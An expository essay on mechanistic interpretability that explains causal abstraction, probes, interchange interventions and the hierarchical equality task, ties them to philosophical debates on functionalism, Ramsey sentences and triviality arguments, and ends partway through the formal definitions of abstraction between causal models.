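# Causal abstraction and causal roles as ways to identify features inside neural networks

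## What it means to find a feature by its causal role

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network's builders choose its architecture and how it learns, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Many researchers try to make sense of them by looking for features. A feature is an internal variable that represents something, such as the mood of a sentence or whether two shapes are the same, and that later steps of the computation use.

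Finding a feature by its causal role means identifying it by what sets its value and what its value then changes in the computation. A thermostat's sensor is a sensor because the room's temperature changes its state and that state switches the heating, whether it is a strip of metal or a chip. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of working with roles inside a network. A researcher can take the network apart and then ask what each component does, or can start from a role and look for the component that fills it. Work based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, mostly starts from the roles. A researcher writes down a small algorithm that might describe what the network does (the high-level algorithm) and searches the network for parts that play the role of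 each variable in the algorithm.

### Layers, hidden states and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a vector a⁽⁰⁾ in *Position*, and each layer l applies a function to the vector it receives, giving a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾). The last layer produces the output. The vector at an intermediate layer is the hidden state, and its entries are the activations of that layer's neurons. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it has one such vector per token position.

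A list of d numbers also gives a point in d-dimensional space, where each neuron is one axis. A direction is any line through the origin, whether or not it lies along an axis, and the value along it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Several directions together span a subspace, such as a plane. For a neuron, a direction or a subspace, we can ask what value it holds on a given input and what happens downstream if that value changes.

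### The hierarchical equality task

For example, in one small task, the solver sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the solver must say whether this relation is the same for both pairs. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, the answer is no. If both pairs are a triangle and a square, the answer is yes, because the objects differ in both.

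The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version of the task in 1983. Psychologists have used it to test for abstract thought because it depends on a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Some theorists held that a neural network without built-in symbols could never generalise on such tasks. Networks trained by standard methods have since done so, which raises the question of how.

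One obvious solution works in two stages. Reduce each object to a 0 or a 1, and call the four inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4. Then:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and C records whether B1 and B2 match. Engineers call this operation XNOR.

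A network can give the right answers without working this way. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. A network that compared A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, or one that checked whether the count of 1s was even, would therefore agree with the algorithm on all sixteen inputs. Neither network would contain anything that records whether A1 equals A2. Their outputs on these inputs can't distinguish them from a network that uses the two-stage solution, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

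### Why single neurons often fail

B1 may not be held by any single neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a small network they wire by hand. Two neurons in its first layer process the first pair. One computes max(0, A1 − A2) and the other max(0, A2 − A1). Neither is enough to determine whether the inputs match, because the first is 0 both for a matching pair and for (0, 1), and the second is 0 both for a matching pair and for (1, 0). Their sum is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and the next layer uses the two neurons only through this sum. In this network, the verdict on the first pair therefore lies along a direction, the diagonal between the two neurons' axes.

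Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if distinct concepts each activate it strongly and interventions on those activations affect the behaviour that goes with each concept. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions and having each one active only rarely. Researchers already knew in the 1980s that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, tend to spread information over many units.

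Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite similar evidence from brains. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the variables of a task could still be read from the population of neurons after the experimenters left out the individually selective ones. The paper also cites a counterexample from image models, where David Bau and colleagues found single units that had a recognisable meaning and changed the network's behaviour when manipulated. It advises researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A neuron may turn out to be the right unit, but a researcher cannot assume so just because the network is built from neurons.

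### What researchers call a feature

When researchers shifted their attention from neurons to directions, they began to call directions "features" too, but the word kept its older meanings. Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace, and leave it to experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything to a human. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They warn that a direction that meets this definition may be only one of several structures connected with the same concept. Other researchers use "feature" for the units that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Sharkey and colleagues call these units "latents"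 because "feature" has too many other uses, and they add that the field still lacks satisfying formal definitions of a feature.

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, a feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. The direction that encodes the pattern is called the feature vector, and the degree to which the pattern is present is called the feature activation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace much of the confusion to the use of "feature" for both the internal thing that represents, which philosophers call the vehicle, and the thing it represents, the content. The Golden Gate Bridge is a feature only in the content sense. A causal role belongs to a vehicle, since only something inside the network can have a value that training or an experimenter might change.

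### Reading a property off a hidden state

For years, the standard way to look for a property inside a network was to train a probe. A researcher records one layer's hidden states on many inputs, labels each input with the property, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is decodable at that layer.

A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if the network does not use that property. Suppose a layer passes A1 and A2 along unchanged. A probe with its own hidden layer can learn to compare them and predict B1 perfectly, even though nothing in the network has compared them. Using a simpler probe helps, since a linear probe cannot compute XNOR from A1 and A2 alone, but it does not remove the problem. The network may compute a property that no later step uses. Or an earlier layer may encode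 some other concept that affects both the hidden state and the output, so that the two correlate even though the decoded property has no influence.

Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. They also cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the property affects the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which then need a causal test.

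### Intervening

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. Joshi and colleagues show what interventions add to probing with the example of refusal, where a chatbot turns down a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable at that layer. If overwriting the hidden state there makes the model refuse more or less often, the researcher can also say that changes at this point alter refusal, at least under the conditions tested. The researcher still hasn't found the mechanism of refusal.

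Hu and colleagues use songbirds to illustrate the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Something similar happens in language models when researchers switch off attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. Later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. An effect on the output therefore shows that a part matters, but not what it does. To identify its role, researchers need a hypothesis specific enough to predict which changes should and should not follow from each manipulation.

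A causal model provides such a hypothesis. It consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a rule that determines each variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. The equality algorithm is a causal model in which B1 has the parents A1 and A2, and C has the parents B1 and B2. Intervening on B1 means replacing its rule with a fixed value, so that B1 no longer depends on the inputs while the rule for C stays the same. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are neurons and whose rules contain the weights, so we can intervene on the network in the same way as on the algorithm.

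*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on one input, the base, while fixing some variable to the value it would have had on another input, the source. Many papers call this operation activation patching when it is applied to neural networks. Because the value comes from a real run, the experimenter does not have to guess which numbers would encode a value such as "different".

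In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. In the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), B1 is 0. Copying B1 from the source to the base makes B1 and B2 both 0, so the algorithm predicts that C changes to 1. This prediction is informative because 1 is the wrong answer for the base input, and the ability to solve the task would not by itself lead a network to produce it. The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the part of the network that is the candidate for B1. In the hand-wired network, the two neurons for the first pair hold (0, 0) on the base and (0, 1) on the source. Copying both sends the next layer the same signal as a mismatched pair. Copying only the first replaces a 0 with a 0 and changes nothing, so that neuron alone fails the test.

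Swaps that should not change the output matter just as much. If the source is (0, 0, 0, 1), B1 is 1 in both runs, so C should stay at 0. A part that carried only A1 would fail this test, because the swap would make the network compare a 0 with a 1.

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this kind of test to three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. After the swap in the example, B1 misrepresents the first two inputs as different when they are the same, and this error affects the answer.

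### Which pairings to allow

Someone who wires a network by hand knows where B1 is, but training leaves no such record. Geiger and colleagues note that the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality give no insight into whether it runs the algorithm. On the account so far, a part of that network plays B1's role if swaps on it have the effects that swaps on B1 have in the algorithm. But this presupposes a list of candidate parts and a rule for translating their numbers into a 0 or a 1. In one trained network, researchers found no match when the candidates were groups of neurons, but they found one when they rotated the hidden state first, which let them use directions as candidates. Whether the network implements the algorithm therefore seems to depend on which kinds of parts the researcher accepts as candidates.

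Suppose we take the layer that only passes A1 and A2 along, and use the pair of relayed values as the candidate for B1. We translate (0, 0) and (1, 1) as "same" and the other two combinations as "different". If the rest of the network receives A1 and A2 only through this layer and goes on to compare the pairs correctly, the candidate passes every swap described above. Yet the network has not compared anything at that point. The comparison is made in the translation, much as it was made in the powerful probe. One researcher may accept the relayed pair as B1 because it has the right causes and effects, while another may reject it because it does not yet contain the result of the comparison. The swaps cannot settle this disagreement because it is about the rules for pairing.

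Geiger, Harding and Icard initially set a minimum condition for implementing an algorithm that permits any one-to-one re-description of the network's variables, however contorted. They acknowledge that such lax rules may allow too many claims about what a system represents. Philosophers have long raised this worry in triviality arguments, which hold that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the mapping between them is loose enough.

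## Philosophical arguments about roles and what fills them

Philosophers of mind faced the problem of loose mappings long before anyone searched a trained network for B1. Many of them are functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its role in a larger system, whatever it is made of. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and the belief that something is wrong with the body. To defend this view, philosophers had to explain how a list of causes and effects can define anything, and why such a list would not fit almost every system.

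### How a theory can define its own terms

The usual method goes back to a paper Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. According to *Ramsey's Ramsey-sentences* (Psillos, 2009), other philosophers mostly ignored the paper until the 1950s. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), David Lewis based an account of definition on Ramsey's method and explained it with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can understand them from the story alone. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This follows from what they already know, so they don't need to assume it to make their theory simpler.

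The equality algorithm can replace the story. Its new terms are B1 and B2. Its old terms, which we already understand, are A1 to A4, C, the numbers 0 and 1, and the causal verb "set". The method then has four steps.

1. Write the theory as one sentence, T[B1, B2]: "A1 and A2 set B1 to 1 if they are equal and to 0 otherwise, A3 and A4 set B2 in the same way, and B1 and B2 set C in the same way."
2. Replace the new terms with variables to get T[x, y]. Any pair of things that makes this true is a realisation of the theory.
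3. Add "there exist" at the front: ∃x∃y T[x, y]. This is the Ramsey sentence. It asserts that something plays each role without naming what does.
4. Require that exactly one pair makes T[x, y] true, and define B1 as the first member of that pair and B2 as the second.

The method defines B1 and B2 together, using only old terms, so the definitions aren't circular even though each term's role mentions the other. In the hand-wired network, one pair of quantities that fits is 1 minus the sum of the two neurons for the first pair of objects, and 1 minus the sum of the two neurons for the second pair. If this is the only pair of quantities that makes T[x, y] true, then B1 is the first quantity.

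Sometimes nothing fits the role a theory describes. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, concluded that "phlogiston" names nothing because nothing does what their theory required. But he did not want one small error to leave all of a theory's terms naming nothing. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, the story is strictly true of no one, yet Y is still Peacock. Lewis therefore let the terms name whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. A direction in a network that passes most of the swaps for B1, but not all, also fits imperfectly, and Lewis gave no figure for "near enough". Papineau (1996) argued that imprecise definitions of theoretical terms do not normally make it indeterminate what the terms refer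 to.

Several things may also fit a role equally well. In 1970 Lewis considered two options, picking one realisation arbitrarily or letting the terms name nothing, and found both unattractive. He chose the second because he thought scientists could reasonably hope that a good theory would have only one realisation. By 1994, in *Reduction of Mind*, he leaned towards calling such a term ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars".

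This problem is common in neural networks. Suppose one layer computes both verdicts, the next layer copies them, and a third compares them. Each verdict now has two fillers, so four pairs make T[x, y] true. Under the 1970 rule, "B1" would name nothing in this network. That is hard to accept, because the network clearly computes whether the first pair matches. It is better to call "B1" ambiguous. The ambiguity does little harm here because one filler is a copy of the other. It would do more harm if two unrelated parts passed the same tests, since they might give different values on untested inputs.

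### Roles, realisers and analysis into simpler capacities

A role is a place in a pattern of causes and effects, and its realiser is whatever occupies that place in a particular system. Lewis used the name of a mental state, such as "pain", for the realiser, so if a certain neural state occupies the pain role in humans, pain in humans is that neural state. Other functionalists use the name for the property of having a state that plays the role. A human and a silicon-based Martian could then share the property of being in pain, even if different physical states play the role in each.

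Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it persuaded many of them that pain could not be one kind of brain state. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block makes the point with Turing machines, which are idealised computers. Many different physical devices can realise any given Turing machine, so if someone equates a state of the machine with a particular physical state, another device will probably supply a counterexample. Lewis could accept this because he allowed that an identification might hold only for one species, or even one person.

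A single network can show multiple realisation too. In the hand-wired network, the two neurons for the first pair hold (1, 0) when the objects are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) when they are 0 and 1. Both states realise B1 = 0, meaning the objects differ. So when researchers report that two networks contain "the same feature", they may mean only that something in each network plays the same role. They need separate evidence to show that the things filling that role resemble each other.

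Robert Cummins's paper *Functional Analysis* (1975) uses roles to explain what a system can do. An assembly line, for example, can build a product because each worker does a simple task and the line puts the tasks in order. Cummins proposed that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole, as identified by this kind of analysis. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body, but it could have a different function in an explanation of another of the body's capacities.

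The equality algorithm is an analysis in Cummins's sense because it breaks the ability to compare two relations into three judgements of "same" or "different". Cummins thought that an analysis explains more when the components are much simpler than the capacity being explained, and when the way they fit together accounts for more of that capacity. By this standard, an analysis that gives one component the whole task explains almost nothing, even if every statement in it is true.

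### Whether a high-level variable can be a cause

A network's weights and the activations of its neurons already determine its output, so B1 may seem to have no causal role of its own. Jaegwon Kim pressed this objection against functionalists about the mind, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He argued that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that effects do not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two gunmen firing fatal shots at the same instant. So if a mental property is distinct from its physical realiser, only the realiser causes anything. Kim's solution was to identify the mental property, in each case, with its realiser. A researcher who takes B1 in the hand-wired network to be a certain sum of activations can give the same answer, because B1 and that sum are then a single cause.

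Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, discusses a similar puzzle about red surfaces. If red is a disposition to reflect certain wavelengths, and the surface's microstructure causes the reflection, it is unclear whether the redness causes anything. It seemed absurd to Lewis to deny that colours cause our experience of colour, but odd to say that colour and microstructure both cause it, redundantly. He judged the second answer close to right, and blamed the puzzle on loose talk of properties as causes.

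James Woodward replied to Kim with a different account of causation, interventionism, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Both B1 and the neurons meet this condition. Critics answered that a proper test of B1 would have to change B1 while holding the neurons fixed, which is impossible because the neurons determine B1. Woodward responded that an experimenter has to hold fixed only the variables that could vary independently of the one being tested. For example, a chemist testing the effect of a gas's temperature does not have to hold the motion of every molecule constant, because that motion determines the temperature.

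Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that a high-level property can be the cause even when its realiser is not. They required a cause to make a difference: the effect occurs if the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. If the input is (0, 1, 1, 1), the neurons for the first pair hold (0, 1), B1 is 0, B2 is 1, and C is 0. Had the neurons not held (0, 1), they might have held (1, 0), the other realiser of "different", and C would still have been 0. Had B1 been 1, C would have been 1. On this reasoning, B1 makes the difference to C and the exact state of the neurons does not.

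The argument depends on which alternatives are closest to what happened. In this network, one could reasonably dispute the verdict on the neurons. Changing a single input takes them from (0, 1) to (0, 0), where C changes, while reaching (1, 0) takes two changes. If (0, 0) is closer, the neurons' exact state also makes a difference to C. B1 makes a difference in either case, which is enough to answer Kim.

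The interventionist reply requires that setting a high-level variable to a given value have the same effect however it is done. Total cholesterol is a well-known example of a variable that fails this condition. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol that have opposite effects on heart disease, so raising it has no definite effect until someone specifies which kind to raise. The sum of the two neurons meets the condition because the next layer uses them only through their sum. If that layer gave them different weights, setting B1 to "different" through (1, 0) and setting it through (0, 1) could change the output in different ways, and an intervention on B1 would no longer be clearly defined.

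### Descriptions that fit too much

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that a description of roles conveys little without specifying the relations between them. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions. Newman pointed out that any large enough collection of things can have any structure, because for a mathematician a relation is just a set of pairs. Suppose we match each of five stones with one member of a family of five, and say that a relation R holds between two stones whenever the first is matched with a parent and the second with that parent's child. The stones then have the structure of the family. So, as Russell conceded, learning that some relation gives the unobserved world a certain structure tells us little more than how many things that world contains.

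The definition of B1 avoids this objection only because "set" keeps its ordinary causal meaning. Lewis used the same defence in 1970 against John Winnie, who had proved that scientific theories cannot have unique realisations. Lewis accepted the proof, but Winnie had let old terms such as "bigger than" change their meaning when they applied to theoretical entities, while Lewis kept the meanings of all old terms fixed. The defence works only if there are old terms whose meanings are already fixed. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis granted that descriptions using old terms can fix the reference of new terms added a few at a time, but denied that description alone could fix the reference of all our terms at once.

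Holding causation fixed still leaves open which physical states to group together. Hilary Putnam used this freedom in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. If the states it passes through in the seven minutes are called s1 to s7, we can define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. A different grouping would match it to a different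 automaton.

John Searle made a less detailed argument of the same kind, in which the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if the right computational structure is enough for a mind, and almost every physical system has every such structure, as both arguments suggest, then almost everything has a mind.

### Counterfactuals and separate parts

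Chalmers objected that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state outside both groups. An automaton also has rules for states it does not enter on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states. To implement an automaton, a system must satisfy a condition for every rule that takes a state P to its successor: if the system were in a state corresponding to P, it would go on to a state corresponding to the successor. Chalmers did not object that a and b are unnatural states, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

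Chalmers then showed that this demand is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate sequence of states. Given any automaton without inputs, one can therefore assign one of its runs to each setting until every state of the automaton has a match. The system then implements every such automaton.

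Taking inputs into account helps, but does not solve the problem. One machine might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the second. Its record is different for every history of inputs, so each history can be labeled with the state the prime-tester would have reached. The layer at the end of the previous section, which only passes A1 and A2 along, is a small record of this kind.

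Chalmers's solution was to require the system to have separate parts. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of substates, and rules determine how each new substate depends on the old ones. A physical system implements the automaton only if each item on the list has its own region of the system and every combination of substates would lead to the right transition, and a rock falls far short of meeting these conditions.

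Chalmers admitted two weaknesses. One is that a system in which every part records the previous state of every other part can still pass. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps, so he could dismiss it as physically impossible. That reply works only for long computations, but the equality algorithm has just two stages, and a network has enough room to record everything at both.

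Chalmers also suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from place to place. Taken literally, the requirement would also rule out the match that Geiger and colleagues report in the trained equality network, where the variables lay along directions that shared the same neurons. But some kind of independence has to remain, because Chalmers showed that without it, the list of substates adds nothing to a single undivided state. Directions at right angles are one candidate, since an experimenter can change the value along one without changing the value along the other. Geiger and colleagues set a much looser minimum condition, which they call "No computation without abstraction". They note that under this condition, a 2025 theorem by Denis Sutter and colleagues revives the triviality argument for neural networks.

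Others doubted the appeal to counterfactuals itself. In 1989, Tim Maudlin asked how blocking a connection that a system is not using could change its conscious experience, and Bishop later disputed Chalmers's use of counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Maudlin's question is hard for theories of consciousness, but it matters less for studying how a network computes, because a connection that is idle on one input may determine the output on the next.

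### The bucket of water

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that the problem returns even when the counterfactuals hold. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* describes Godfrey-Smith's example, which starts with a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine needs three internal states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. The coins are then dropped into a bucket of water instead. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before, and the ripples disturb the air above in a unique way. An output device on the bucket sorts these disturbances into "nothing", "Coke" and "Coke and 5 cents change". If the water's states are grouped by the outputs they would lead to, the bucket has the machine's three states, with the right transitions for every sequence of coins.

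The output device is mainly responsible for the behaviour in this example. Godfrey-Smith called such a device a transducer layer, and he held that the right one could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent agent. If the system then also counts as having the agent's internal organisation, describing that organisation adds nothing to a description of the behaviour.

A defender of Chalmers can answer that real parts must work in every combination, so any physical state that counts as a value of the first part must behave correctly alongside any state that counts as a value of the second. Godfrey-Smith thought this requirement was too strong, because bodies age, and a person's brain might not work if one half were suddenly in the state it was in at age five. But this objection is weak for a trained network with fixed weights. In an interchange intervention, researchers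 can combine part of the hidden state from one run with the rest from another and observe the result.

Schiller proposes a similar test for the bucket. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if exchanging them would preserve the system's overall behaviour. The bucket fails because the exchange changes the ripples, so someone has to readjust the output device. In a network, the later layers serve as the output device, and keeping their weights fixed rules out such readjustment.

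These tests exclude rocks, walls and buckets, but they admit a layer that only relays its inputs. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) both count as "same", either can replace the other, whatever the second pair is, and a network that makes the comparison later will still answer correctly. Rejecting the relayed pair as a filler for B1 therefore requires restricting which groupings are allowed. Lewis believed that such a restriction could be objective, because some properties are more natural than others. His example of a gerrymandered property was being "a club or a tub or a pub". Chalmers's doubt about drawing that line applies here too, and physics offers little help, since it gives no reason to prefer one way of grouping a network's activations over another.

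### When a filler represents something

Filling a role may not be enough to make an internal state represent anything. The three conditions that Geiger and colleagues add (information, use and possible misrepresentation) come from Jacqueline Harding. The last condition separates representations from mere traces such as smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

Suppose the second pair of objects in the equality task is a pair of faces, and B2 is meant to represent whether they have the same expression. In the algorithm, B2 meets all three conditions. When the algorithm runs normally, B2's value correlates perfectly with whether the expressions match. C depends on B2, and the algorithm needs the right value of B2 to answer correctly. If both faces smile but an experimenter sets B2 to 0, B2 is wrong, and so is C as long as B1 is right. Geiger and colleagues suggest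 that whatever realises B2 inherits B2's content, given that the inputs and outputs already have content. In the hand-wired network, the two neurons for the second pair would then together represent whether the faces have the same expression.

The relayed pair also meets Harding's conditions. The values of A3 and A4 carry the information, later layers use it, and an experimenter can overwrite (1, 1) with (1, 0) so that the network treats two smiling faces as different. A critic can reply that the overwritten state misrepresents the second face, not the relation between the two. Harding's conditions don't settle which reading is right, because more than one proposed content can meet them.

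Geiger and colleagues give a stranger case, a circuit with two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing reads D1. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies D2. Overwriting D1 never changes the answer, so D1 appears to fail the condition of use. Geiger and colleagues still count B1 as present and all three conditions as satisfied, because they allow "setting B1" to mean fixing D1 and rewiring D2 at the same time.

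## The mathematics of matching two causal models

To decide whether fixing D1 and rewiring D2 sets B1, we need a criterion for when one causal model describes another. Researchers who study causality have proposed several such criteria since 2017. Each tests whether interventions have matching effects in a low-level model L, such as a neural network, and a high-level model H, such as the equality algorithm. The criteria differ in how freely a researcher may pair the states of L with the states of H.

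### Exact transformation

One of the most general definitions comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It uses two maps. The first, τ, translates states: given a value for every variable in L, it returns a value for every variable in H. The second, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if every intervention i that the researcher allows on L satisfies

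τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)),

where Run(L, i) is the list of values that L's variables take once i is in place. We can carry out i on the network, let the network run and translate what we find, or we can translate i first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same result. Rubenstein and colleagues allow for chance, so in their version both sides of the equation are probability distributions. Geiger and colleagues leave the probabilities out because they are mainly concerned with networks that always give the same output for the same input.

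The definition also puts two conditions on ω. First, every allowed intervention on H must have at least one counterpart on L, so that "set B1 to 0" always describes something an experimenter could do to the network. Second, if one low-level intervention includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does. The second condition fails if, for example, X1 is always 1, X2 varies, and H records only their sum. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X1 to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The experimenter has only added a step at the low level, but at the high level they would have to undo the first intervention to carry out the second.

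We can use this definition to work out when an average can act as a cause. Suppose Z1 = W1 + 3W2 and Z2 = 2W1. Adding 1 to either W adds 3 to the total of the Zs, so the average of the Zs is always three times the average of the Ws. A model containing only the two averages is therefore an exact transformation of the full model. If Z2 were 2W1 + W2 instead, adding 1 to W2 would add 4 to the total, while adding 1 to W1 would still add 3. Two interventions that gave the Ws the same average could then have different effects, and no single high-level intervention could match both. Total cholesterol fails as a high-level cause for the same reason.

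Even when the averages match, the researcher can allow only interventions that set both Ws at once, since setting W1 alone does not fix the average. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would no longer be exact if they allowed more interventions. They also acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations a model may have.

### Matches between unrelated models

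Beckers and Halpern (2018) objected in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is far too permissive. If two models allow no interventions and their outside conditions never vary, each has only one possible run, however different the models are. The equation then holds if τ sends every state of one model to the single run of the other, and it holds in the opposite direction too. Putnam's rock matched an automaton in much the same way, on only one run.

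The problem remains even when some interventions are allowed. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, while X1 and X2 are unconnected in another. The researcher may set X1 in the first model, and may set both variables in the second, but only to the same value. X1 and X2 are then equal in both models, so if ω pairs these interventions, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Yet X1 causes X2 only in the first model. In the second, the variables are equal because the researcher always sets them to the same value.

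Beckers and Halpern's main remedy was to let τ determine ω. An intervention that fixes some low-level variables is compatible with every low-level state in which those variables have the fixed values. If τ maps this set of states onto exactly the high-level states in which Y equals y, the intervention corresponds to setting Y to y. Suppose 99 voters are split into three blocs of 33, and the high-level variables are the number of votes in favour in each bloc. Fixing all 33 votes in the first bloc, with 20 in favour, corresponds to setting that bloc's total to 20. Fixing a single vote in favour only rules out a total of 0, so it corresponds to no intervention on the totals. In the example of X1 and X2, τ maps every state to itself, so ω must map every intervention to itself, and the two models no longer match.

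They also required every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state, so H cannot contain details that L lacks. They call a model that meets these requirements an abstraction of L. It is a strong abstraction if every conceivable intervention on H also has a low-level counterpart and the equation holds for every low-level intervention that τ can translate.

Some sensible descriptions are abstractions but not strong ones. Suppose we describe a 100 by 100 grid of black and white pixels by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and we can't set one to 5,000 while leaving the other free to take any value. The two counts still describe the grid correctly if we only set them together.

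### Constructive abstraction

In a constructive abstraction, the high-level variables cannot overlap in this way. The researcher divides L's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in H, plus a group of leftovers that H ignores. Each variable in H has its own map, which computes its value from the values in its group. Together these maps make up τ, and the equation must hold as before.

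Constructive abstraction is the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, and they expected it to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These count against the conjecture unless the technical conditions exclude them.

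The hand-wired network for the equality task shows how the definition works. Its inputs x1 to x4 are each 0 or 1, and ReLU(n) means max(0, n). The first layer has four neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
- h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let a = h1 + h2, which equals |x1 − x2|, and let b = h3 + h4, which equals |x3 − x4|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron adds the first two, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

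y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

Geiger and colleagues translate y = 0 as C = 1 and any positive y as C = 0. One version of their paper omits the minus signs from the two 0.99 weights, which would make the network wrongly output 1.98 for two mismatched pairs. The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* has the right signs in its formula for a larger network of the same design.

To match the algorithm, we pair each input with its own A, the group {h1, h2} with B1, the group {h3, h4} with B2, and y with C. We leave the second layer unpaired. The map for B1 gives 1 if h1 equals h2 and 0 otherwise, and the map for B2 does the same with h3 and h4.

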